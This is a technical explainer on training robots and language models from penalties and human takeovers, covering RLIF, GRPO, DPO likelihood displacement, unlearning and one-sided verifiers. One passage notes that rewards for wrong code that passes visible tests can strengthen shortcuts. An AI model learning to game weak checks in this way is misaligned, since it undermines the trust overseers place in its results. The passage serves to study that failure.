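In RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), a robot acts while a person watches. When the person takes over, the program gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last move before the takeover. Every other move, including the person's own, gets 0. The person may steer for a few steps before handing back control, and may take over several times in one attempt.

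The program stores all these moves and trains on them without a hand-written reward for the task. It uses an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from moves the current policy would not have chosen. The robot then tries again with the new policy.

The main alternative is imitation. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. Small errors take the robot into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors, so the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell introduced DAgger, in which an expert specifies what to do in the states the learner reaches, so the error grows only in proportion to the task's length. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, the expert takes over at will and the robot learns to copy the expert's actions. Both methods work best when the expert's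 actions are nearly optimal.

### A supervisor who brakes late

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a stationary lorry. At 60 metres and again at 40 metres, it can keep its speed or brake gently. Braking gently at 60 metres is enough, but waiting until 40 metres is too late, and the supervisor then slams on the brakes at 20 metres.

HG-DAgger adds one example to its data, braking hard at 20 metres. The supervisor did nothing at 60 or 40 metres, so the car gets no new example there. It learns to drive up to the lorry at full speed and then brake hard.

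RLIF gives −1 to the move from 40 to 20 metres. Take a Q-learner whose estimates start at 0, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, which keeps its speed when two moves tie. Each takeover ends the attempt:

| Attempt | Move at 60 m | Move at 40 m | Estimates at 60 m (keep speed, brake) | Estimates at 40 m (keep speed, brake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep speed | Keep speed | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 2 | Keep speed | Brake gently | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
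| 3 | Keep speed | Keep speed | −0.9, 0 | −1, −1 |
| 4 | Brake gently | None needed | −0.9, 0 | −1, −1 |

After three takeovers, the car brakes at 60 metres, which the supervisor never demonstrated. The penalty was applied to a move made too late to prevent the takeover, and the value updates passed it back to an earlier move, when the car could still avoid the takeover.

A car that never moved would avoid takeovers just as well, so RLIF can teach a task only if the supervisor also takes over when the robot does nothing useful.

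### Good judges with poor skills

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hand that had to turn a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Simulated experts of varying skill supervised the robots. An expert usually took over when a separate value estimate rated the expert's action clearly above the robot's, and seldom otherwise. For comparison, other experts took over at random. The scores are success rates for the pen and percentages of a reference score for the other tasks:

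| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | Best of four DAgger variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 43 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The paper reports an average two- to threefold gain over the best DAgger variants. The ratios in the table average about 2.3, but nearly all of the gain comes from the weaker experts. The average ratio is only 1.1 with the strongest expert for each task and 3.9 with the weakest.

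RLIF could outperform a weak expert because the value estimate used to decide when to take over was much better than the expert's own actions. When the researchers made that estimate worse, the walker's score with the weakest expert fell from 103 to 34. Random takeovers usually led to lower scores too, although the hopper still scored well with them. RLIF also had some help from skilled behaviour, since its initial data included 10 or 50 recordings of expert runs.

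The researchers proved a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(J, E) + δε/(1 − γ)

E is the shortfall of the expert's own policy, and J is the shortfall of the policy the expert uses as a standard when judging the robot. The expert tolerates actions that are worse by up to δ, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from these two policies. DAgger has the same limit with E in place of the minimum, so only RLIF benefits from an expert who judges better than they act. Small tolerated errors add up, and the last term is 5 when γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. The proof also assumes that the expert usually takes over when an action is worse by more than δ.

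A human operator used RLIF to teach a real robot arm two tasks from camera images. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

### When people step in

Simulated experts that compare single actions are a poor model of human supervisors. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs totaling about 200,000 moves. The researchers judged the moves using value estimates from fully trained policies.

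The robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times. People took over when progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. A rule based on single bad actions, like the one in the RLIF simulations, predicted 45% of takeovers in new data, and 11% of its predictions were right. A rule based on recent progress predicted 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right.

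The corrections were often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Reaching the goal took on average 3.16 times as many steps after a correcting action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times in demonstrations, so people steered worse when they took over from the robot than when they controlled it from the start. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from success when the person gave back control than when they took over.

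These findings support RLIF's premise that the teacher's correction may not be worth copying, but they also show that the last move before a takeover may not be the one at fault. In another test, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps, and HG-DAgger did somewhat better.

The limit alone doesn't explain why RLIF succeeded on the real arm, which made ten decisions a second, or at most 12,000 in 20 minutes. The tasks, starting data and operators all differed, and eight people who already knew how to steer robots remotely are a small sample. Still, Teegavarapu and colleagues showed that the choice of simulated supervisor can change which method looks best. The six methods ranked in the same order as they did with real people only when the simulated supervisor was the progress-based one.

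### Learning from the absence of a takeover

A supervisor who leaves the robot alone also provides information. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, modelled this by assuming that people weigh the benefit of a takeover against the effort. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of a takeover is

Φ(value of the person's action − value they expect from the robot's action − c)

where c is the effort of taking over. If the person's action is worth 2 more than they expect from the robot's and c is 1, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If c is 3, it falls to 16%. A robot whose controls are awkward to take over will therefore receive fewer takeovers for the same mistakes, and shouldn't conclude that its moves were good.

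The program learns a policy that explains both the takeovers and their absence. In simulated tests with 15 attempts, it matched or beat RLIF, whose results were unreliable with so little data. On a real robot arm that had to put a block through a matching hole, it reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each. But the model uses only the current state, so it can't represent a person who waits to see whether the robot recovers.

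### Which moves deserve the blame

If the fault lies several steps before the takeover, a designer can penalise those steps directly. *Res-HIL* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward for steps before a takeover, with smaller penalties for earlier steps. With an initial penalty of 1 and a decay factor of 0.5, the last three steps before a takeover lose 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in that order, even if some were harmless. The method applies the penalty only for the first few takeovers in an attempt, so that a long series doesn't outweigh the reward for success.

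Applying the final outcome to every move can also mislead the learner. If a person rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the program rewards the mistakes that made the rescue necessary, and if the attempt fails after a good correction, the program penalises the correction. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) therefore applies the outcome only to the moves the robot makes after it regains control.

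In the first seconds of taking over a humanoid robot, operators have to match their posture to the robot's, and they often hesitate or pull its hands back. In *ROVE* (2026), a robot that copied every takeover with HG-DAgger became hesitant and did worse than one trained only on demonstrations. *ROVE* places a penalty of 500 at the end of this adjustment period, so that the hesitation gets a low value and only the recovery after it gets a high one. The robot erased marks from a whiteboard in 65% of trials with this placement, compared with 50% when the penalty came at the start of the takeover. The difference is three of 20 trials, so the evidence for the exact timing is weak. Changing how far into the future the value estimates extended raised the success rate to 80%.

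### Rewarding the correction as well

Mobile robots have learned quickly from methods that penalise the robot's action and reward the person's. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a delivery robot and a four-legged robot without a task reward. When a person takes over, the program pushes the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the action the robot would have taken towards −1. Ordinary value updates spread these values to other states, and the robot also learns to imitate the person.

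Training took 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervision. In a corridor, the delivery robot avoided people walking around it in 90% of trials, compared with 45% for behavioural cloning with about the same amount of human data. The four-legged robot learned to follow a person and kept up through sharp turns in all 20 trials, although nobody had shown it such turns. The cloned policy failed every time. The tests on real robots compared the method only with behavioural cloning, so they can't show how much the penalty contributed.

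Rewarding the correction can undo the benefit of RLIF in the braking example. Hard braking at 20 metres would have a value of +1. With γ = 0.9, keeping speed would be worth 0.9 at 40 metres and 0.81 at 60 metres. If braking early brings no takeover and so has a value of 0, the car learns to drive towards the lorry. Peng and colleagues assume that the person acts optimally, but this supervisor doesn't.

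Teegavarapu and colleagues also reward people's actions, but they prevent this leak. Their robot learns one set of values from the task reward alone and a second set that adds a bonus for the person's actions. Estimates of future reward in the second set come from the first set's values. The bonus therefore makes hard braking at 20 metres more attractive without making it attractive to reach that point. With a single set of values, larger bonuses made learning fail.

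On real robots, this method achieved success rates 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the methods it was compared with, and needed about 30% less human effort. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the method succeeded in 50% of trials, while a version without the bonus never did. HG-DAgger was competitive only when simulated experts gave perfect corrections.

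### Predicting what the operator would avoid

A robot can also learn to predict takeovers and avoid them. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for a robot hand with 16 joints. Given an action, this network predicts the next state, the reward, and the probability that the operator will take over at the next step. When the program improves the policy, it subtracts 0.4 times this probability from an action's score.

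The hand learned five tasks, such as picking up a toy brick and opening a drawer. Its success rates were 17 to 30 percentage points higher than those of a similar system without the world model. Near the end of training on the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps, compared with 11.3% without the world model. When the researchers stopped the policy from using the predicted takeovers, the operator had to help for longer.

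They deliberately kept the prediction out of the reward and the value estimates. A takeover can reflect the operator's habits or attention as well as real danger, and value updates would spread those influences to many earlier states, so the robot might avoid harmless positions. But a warning that looks one step ahead can't teach the car in the braking example to brake at 60 metres, as RLIF did, because the takeover is still two steps away. The car would have to learn to brake there from the task reward.

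The kind of harm needless takeovers do depends on their pattern. Under RLIF, a supervisor who takes over at random in 5% of steps has about the same effect as a penalty of 0.05 per step, with some added noise. But a supervisor who always takes over at roundabouts teaches the car to avoid them.

Yin and colleagues limited such habits with a fixed rule. The operator could take over only if the hand was about to leave its workspace, had dropped the object or was losing its grip. One person supervised every run and knew which method was being trained. The researchers expect that they might need to recalibrate the system for a more cautious or less cautious operator.

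### Automating the supervisor

Programs can do much of the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene* (2026) has the learning system detect when an attempt has become unproductive and call a recovery policy. The system learns both skills before task training begins, so they don't adapt as the robot improves.

In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the intervention agent learns alongside the robot. The agent chooses between leaving the robot's policy in control, steering the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and running a program of movements for the task. It receives the task reward minus a penalty for each call for help and for long periods of control. The penalty applies to the agent that provides the help, while the robot's policy learns from the task reward and the assisted moves.

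Good help can hide how much the robot has learned. The system therefore regularly makes the robot work without automated help for a while, and lengthens these periods if it does well. These are averages over five tasks on a real arm:

| Method | Success rate | Steps controlled by a person |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, with a human operator | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL, using one demonstration | 73.67% | 14.29% |
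| *UniIntervene* | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| *UniIntervene++* | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The robot still had help in 56.04% of its training steps, almost all of it automated. In a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, as its success rate without help rose from 0 to 88%. The remaining human takeovers came mostly early in training, when the robot moved into unsafe positions. On two of the tasks, Lin and colleagues also trained a version without the program of movements, and it never succeeded. The small amount of human control therefore depended on a program that could already do much of each task.

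## How does a penalty change a language model?

When a person takes over a robot's controls, the timing shows roughly when the robot went wrong. A verifier that rejects a language model's answer gives less information about where the mistake is, because its single verdict may cover thousands of tokens. Training on that verdict can make a right answer more likely, but it can also move probability to a different mistake, or away from good answers that resemble the rejected one.

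### One penalty, three tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score called a logit, written z(v), and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

π(v) = e^z(v) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

Zhu and colleagues, who trained models with a verifier, worked out how each verdict changes the logits at a position where the model wrote token y. The changes are proportional to:

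| Token | After a penalty | After a reward |
|---|---|---|
| y, the token the model wrote | −π(y)(1 − π(y)) | +π(y)(1 − π(y)) |
| Any other token v | +π(v)π(y) | −π(v)π(y) |

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the model writes the first. If the logits change by exactly these amounts, the results are:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
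| Change in logit after a penalty | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Probability after a penalty | 50.4% | 38.3% | 11.3% |
| Change in logit after a reward | +0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Probability after a reward | 68.9% | 22.6% | 8.5% |

A penalty takes probability away from the token the model wrote, and the probabilities the model already had (its prior) determine where it goes. About 86% of it goes to the second most likely token. If that token is right, the model improves quickly. If only the third most likely token is right, most of the freed probability goes to another mistake, which will need further penalties. A reward raises the probability of the token the model wrote, but it has the drawback of lowering all the alternatives, even one that leads to the right answer by another route.

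Wrong answers also contain a lot of ordinary grammar and correct arithmetic, which the model should keep. The formula partly protects these, because a token with a probability of 99% loses only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 from its logit, about a twenty-fourth of the loss in the example. An entropy bonus, another way to keep answers varied, lacks this protection because it lowers the most confident predictions and raises implausible tokens. Even so, Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of penalty-only training, and that rewarding right answers at a tenth of the weight prevented this.

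The size of the penalty can also depend on the model's other answers to the same problem. In GRPO, an algorithm that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes a group of N answers to each problem. If k of them are right, each wrong answer scores −√(k/(N − k)) and each right one scores √((N − k)/k). A wrong answer scores −1.73 when six of eight answers are right, but only −0.38 when one of eight is right. The model therefore gets a heavier penalty for failing a problem that it usually solves. If all eight answers are wrong, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from the grading.

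### When the penalised token was unlikely

The table includes the factor π(y) because the model rarely writes an unlikely token. Once the model has written one, algorithms such as GRPO divide that factor out. A penalty then lowers the token's logit in proportion to 1 − π(y) and raises every other logit in proportion to its own probability, so it has a large effect when the token is rare.

In the example, a penalty on the third token changes the three logits by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. The first token's probability rises from 60% to 71%, and the third's falls from 10% to 3%. The second token's probability also falls, from 30% to 26%, because its logit rose only half as much as the first token's. If the second token was the right one, penalising the third has made the right answer less likely.

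Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They used it to explain why direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes even the preferred answers less likely if it runs for too long. The pairs often come from a fixed collection that the model did not write, so the rejected answers can be ones it would almost never produce, yet DPO keeps penalising them at nearly full strength. *SPS* (2026) extends this from single tokens to whole answers, arguing that penalising an improbable answer concentrates probability on the most probable one.

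This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties kept a model's answers varied, because their model learned from answers it had just written. A model mostly writes tokens it considers likely, and penalising a likely token spreads probability across the others. Penalising an unlikely token concentrates probability on the most likely one.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that squeezing happens because penalties make the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the training loss curves most sharply. To counter this, the paper uses sharpness-aware minimization, an existing training method that favours flatter regions of the loss.

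### Good answers that resemble bad ones

In the three-token example, each logit could change independently of the others. In a real network, all the logits depend on shared parameters, so a penalty on one answer also affects others with a similar internal representation. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers during preference training.

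DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely, because its loss depends only on how likely one is relative to the other. Suppose both answers start at 40%, and training lowers the preferred one to 20% and the rejected one to 2%. The loss improves because the preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But answers outside the pair now have 78% of the probability, up from 20%.

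To see where it goes, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, for some of the pairs:

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Opposite or different words that gained |
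|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | None notable |

In the last row, the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". The reversals of meaning happened when the preferred and rejected words were similar.

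A small calculation shows how this can happen. A model computes each token's logit by multiplying its internal state by the token's list of numbers. Suppose each list has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the difference between their lists, (0.5, −1). A step of that size changes the logit of "Never" by −1.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. If all three words started with equal probabilities, the probability of "No" falls from 33% to 25% and that of "Yes" rises to 68%. This happens because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving the internal state away from "Never" also moves it towards agreement.

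For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar a model's internal states are while it processes the two answers. In their experiments, removing the highest-scoring pairs from the training data prevented harmful shifts, such as a model losing much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall in probability on test prompts, so displacement isn't confined to the examples a model trains on.

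### One omitted prime number

Training with a verifier can have a similar effect even though the model learns from its own fresh answers. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight answers to a mathematics problem, made a single GRPO update, and recorded how the probability of the right answers changed. They restored the original model before each new problem. The probability of the right answers barely rose on some problems and fell on others. When the researchers left out the penalties, the gains were usually much larger.

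The worst cases were problems where the wrong answers were nearly right. One problem was to count the odd prime numbers below 30. A rejected answer correctly listed the primes and defined the odd numbers, then looked for the numbers in both sets but missed 29, so it counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalised every token of this answer equally. The penalties that did the most damage to right answers were those on words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a right answer also needs.

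Deng and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty on those tokens. For each token in a wrong answer, their method estimates how much penalising it would lower the probability of the right answers in the same group, and it weakens the penalty if the estimate exceeds a threshold. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with selective penalties |
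|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The improvement is consistent but is based on few problems. One of the five benchmarks has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average, so solving one more of them raises the average by about 0.67 percentage points, which is most of the mathematics model's gain of 0.8. The probability measurements are stronger evidence, because selective penalties helped on every problem tested, and exempting the same number of random tokens from the penalty helped much less.

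Removing penalties did worse than ordinary GRPO in this study. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise recommends judging the tokens of wrong answers individually instead of ignoring those answers, since penalties may help a model explore. Displacement can be more serious in models that use tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links it to the collapse of training in models that search for information, and finds that it gets worse when the model gave the wrong answers a low probability or when the wrong answers resemble right ones.

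### Why wrong answers can get longer

Penalties can also make a model write more. An answer ends when the model produces an end marker, and a penalty on the answer lowers the probability of that marker along with everything else in the answer. The model is then more likely to keep writing.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second cause in PPO. The model receives a reward or penalty at the last token, and PPO passes it back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by a setting λ at each step. With λ = 0.95, the amounts assigned to all the tokens add up to at most 20 times the original reward or penalty, however long the answer is. PPO then averages over the tokens. If the model's value estimates are 0, a penalty of 0.5 averages about 0.1 per token in a 100-token answer but only 0.01 in a 1,000-token answer. PPO therefore discourages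 short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. With a reward, the same arithmetic favours short right answers.

To test this, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems it never solved, so every answer earned −0.5. The training loss fell as the answers grew longer, although the model got no closer to a solution. With GRPO, by contrast, answers to unsolvable problems shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every answer in a group was wrong, so the scores were all 0 and training was driven only by a term that kept the model close to its original version.

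Fatemi and colleagues argue that much of the growth in answer length during training comes from penalties rather than a need for more reasoning, although longer answers sometimes reach a solution and training then rewards them. Right answers tend to be shorter. On a standard mathematics test, one model averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers and 11,519 for wrong ones. This comparison alone can't show that length causes errors, because hard problems make answers both longer and more often wrong.

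More direct evidence came from a second round of PPO training on just eight problems that the models could sometimes solve, where rewards could favour brevity:

| | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% to 81.0% | 4,842 to 1,965 | 92.9% to 90.3% | 3,718 to 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% to 30.0% | 12,104 to 6,752 | 53.3% to 51.7% | 10,510 to 6,632 |
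| AMC 2023 | 70.6% to 69.4% | 7,847 to 2,936 | 89.4% to 88.1% | 5,674 to 3,220 |
| Science questions (MMLU-STEM) | 40.6% to 53.1% | 2,597 to 821 | 50.7% to 58.1% | 1,093 to 701 |

The answers became much shorter, but accuracy fell slightly on all three mathematics tests. Average accuracy over the four tests rose slightly, but only because accuracy rose on the science questions.

### A penalty that fades

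A penalty on a fixed piece of text keeps pushing the text's probability down, however low it already is. As the probability π(y) approaches 0, the push on the text's logits, 1 − π(y), approaches its maximum. A model that learns from its own answers avoids this because it stops writing the text, which ends the penalties. But developers sometimes want a model to forget particular material, such as private data, so the program penalises the same passages repeatedly.

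Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that the simplest method, running ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text, soon ruins the model. It briefly forgets the right things and then produces gibberish. Their alternative takes the DPO loss and drops the preferred answer:

loss = (2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

Here π is the current probability of the unwanted answer, π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a setting. This has the same effect as multiplying the ordinary penalty by the weight

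W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start, π equals π_ref, so W is 1. With β = 1, W falls to 0.18 when the answer is ten times less likely than it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. A smaller β makes the penalty last longer. With β = 0.1, W reaches 0.18 only when the answer is ten billion times less likely. For a 100-token answer, this requires each token to become only about a fifth less likely.

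The researchers proved that, in a simple classification model, reversed training moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while the new loss moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. They then tested language models that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors and had to forget some of them. Only the new loss, combined with ordinary training on the remaining biographies, made a model convincingly forget a tenth of the authors while keeping most of its other abilities.

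### Trusting rejections but not acceptances

Many verifiers are much better at finding errors than at confirming correctness. If a program fails one test, it has a bug. If it passes two tests, it may still fail the next ten. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability. They measured it with answers from the model Qwen3-4B, comparing cheap checks with full test suites or known solutions:

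| Benchmark | Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and allowed values | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
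| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The same model looks for errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The four scores are perfect by design, because the checks test only conditions that every right answer must meet. Ordinary training rewards every accepted answer, so on TACO nearly two-thirds of its rewards would go to wrong programs. As the model learns to pass the visible tests, these rewards can strengthen shortcuts that a fuller check would catch.

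The researchers' method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization, penalises rejected answers with Zhang and colleagues' fading loss and never rewards accepted ones. The loss wasn't enough by itself, because on a hard problem every answer may be wrong, and penalising them all moves probability towards new mistakes, which are then penalised too. The method therefore multiplies each penalty by the share of answers to the same problem that passed the check, using accepted answers only as a sign that the model has better answers to move probability towards. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the 12 rejected ones get a quarter of the usual penalty. If none passes, there is no penalty.

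Xu and colleagues measured pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was fully correct. Qwen3-4B averaged 46.85% over the five benchmarks before training, 48.93% after GRPO and 52.86% after the new method. With Zhu and colleagues' combination of full penalties and small rewards, it reached 50.69%. The larger Qwen3-8B scored 49.35% with the fading loss alone and 52.13% when the weight for accepted answers was added.

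These averages come from the problems used in training, although training used only the checks that were easy to run, so tests on other problems are more informative. After training on CodeContests, the model averaged 29.49% on three unfamiliar coding benchmarks, compared with 23.66% before training and 23.30% after GRPO. On CodeContests, the method also reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 20.7% to 16.6%.

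A user who wants a single answer might still choose GRPO, because one attempt on CodeContests succeeded 37.23% of the time after GRPO and 26.87% after the new method. The new method also needs a check that catches many errors. On OlympiadBench, where the model caught only an eighth of its own wrong answers, the advantage over GRPO shrank to 0.89 points, and GRPO did slightly better with Qwen3-8B. The fading penalty also doesn't make training entirely stable. For every method that relied mainly on penalties, the researchers monitored the model's randomness and kept the last version saved before the randomness got out of control.

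### A teacher for every token

The other remedies still start from one verdict per answer and have to guess which tokens deserve the blame. If a stronger model is available, it can judge each token directly. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token after the same preceding text. The score for a token is

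log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

The score is negative when the student gives a token a higher probability than the teacher does. Its average over the tokens the student might write is never positive, and is 0 only when the two models give every token the same probability. On-policy distillation therefore penalises the student for departing from the teacher, although individual tokens can have a positive score.

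The three-token example shows a teacher's advantage over a verifier. Suppose the third token is right, and the teacher gives the tokens probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%. Their scores are −2.48, −1.79 and +2.20. Averaged over what the student writes, the logits change in proportion to −0.41, +0.01 and +0.40, so the teacher's probabilities determine which token gains. A verifier's penalty on the first token changed the third token's logit in proportion to only +0.06, because the student's prior determined where the probability went.

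Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues described on-policy distillation for language models in 2023, and it became more common in 2025. "Qwen3 Technical Report", published in May 2025, compares the method with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. These figures don't include the time spent training the teacher.

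In October 2025 Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that an existing reinforcement-learning program can use the token scores with little change, by substituting them for the verifier's reward. They used a discount factor of 0, so each token was rewarded or penalized only by its own score. In one of their examples, the tokens that began a mistaken line of reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from what the student had already written. In the prime-number problem, by contrast, GRPO penalized the correct steps before the omission of 29 as much as the omission itself.

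The teacher can be the model itself instead of a larger one, as in work by Jonas Hübotter and colleagues from January 2026. After a failed attempt, the model rereads its answer with extra information, such as the error message from a program that crashed, and its revised probabilities supply the scores. This turns a rejection into feedback on particular tokens, provided the model can interpret the error message.

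## How does training with penalties compare with positive-only training?

A language model that already solves many of its training problems can learn about as much from penalties for wrong answers alone as from rewards for right answers alone, and training on penalties keeps its answers more varied. Other models have done badly when trained on either signal alone. A simulated robot arm that started with no skill learned more slowly when researchers added a penalty to its reward.

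### Removing one signal

A fair comparison uses the same starting model, problems, number of sampled answers and training steps, and removes only the rewards for right answers or only the penalties for wrong ones. Comparing reinforcement learning with imitation of expert solutions isn't fair because it also changes who wrote the answers. Even a fair comparison gives the two methods different amounts of data. If a model gets six of eight answers right, positive-only training uses six answers and penalty-only training uses two. The programmer also has to turn off the usual step that subtracts the average reward in each batch, because if every remaining answer scores +1, this step changes every score to 0 and the model learns nothing.

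Zhu and colleagues ran such a comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that specialises in mathematics. After training it on their 7,500 problems, which come from a collection called MATH, they sampled 256 answers to every test problem and calculated pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The results for one attempt and for 256 attempts, in per cent, were:

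| Test | Before training | Positive-only | Penalty-only | GRPO (both) | Penalties plus rewards at a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, pass@1 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| MATH, pass@256 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| AMC23, pass@1 | 41.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 |
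| AMC23, pass@256 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

With one attempt, penalty-only and positive-only training scored within two points of each other on every test. With many attempts, positive-only training did worse than no training, falling behind the untrained model at four attempts on MATH and at eight on AMC23. On AIME, the positive-only and untrained models were nearly level from 16 to 128 attempts, and the gap at 256 was only one of the test's 30 problems.

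A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@k falls if it becomes reliable on some problems and stops solving others. Suppose it solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 10%. Across the two, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is about 91%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@16 falls to 50%.

### Why the two signals differ at all

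Every answer is either right or wrong, so lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of a right one. As Zhu and colleagues define them, the objectives for positive-only and penalty-only training differ only by a constant. The two would change the model in the same way if the program could average over every answer the model might write. In practice, the program uses only eight answers per problem, so the changes can differ.

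Suppose a model gives a common correct solution to a problem 50% of the time, a rare correct solution 10% of the time, and a mistake the other 40%. With a step size of 0.1, rewarding the common solution lowers the probability of the rare one from 10% to 9.8%. Penalising the mistake raises it to 10.1%, and rewarding the rare solution itself raises it to 11.3%. Averaged over all possible answers, rewards and penalties help the rare solution equally. But rewards help it only when the model writes it, and in the 43% of groups of eight answers that don't include it, rewarding the common solution makes it less likely.

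This fits what happened to the model's entropy, which fell quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to its original level under penalty-only training. GRPO came in between. (Zhu and colleagues' program also averages over the tokens of each answer and makes several updates from each batch, so sampling may not explain the whole difference.)

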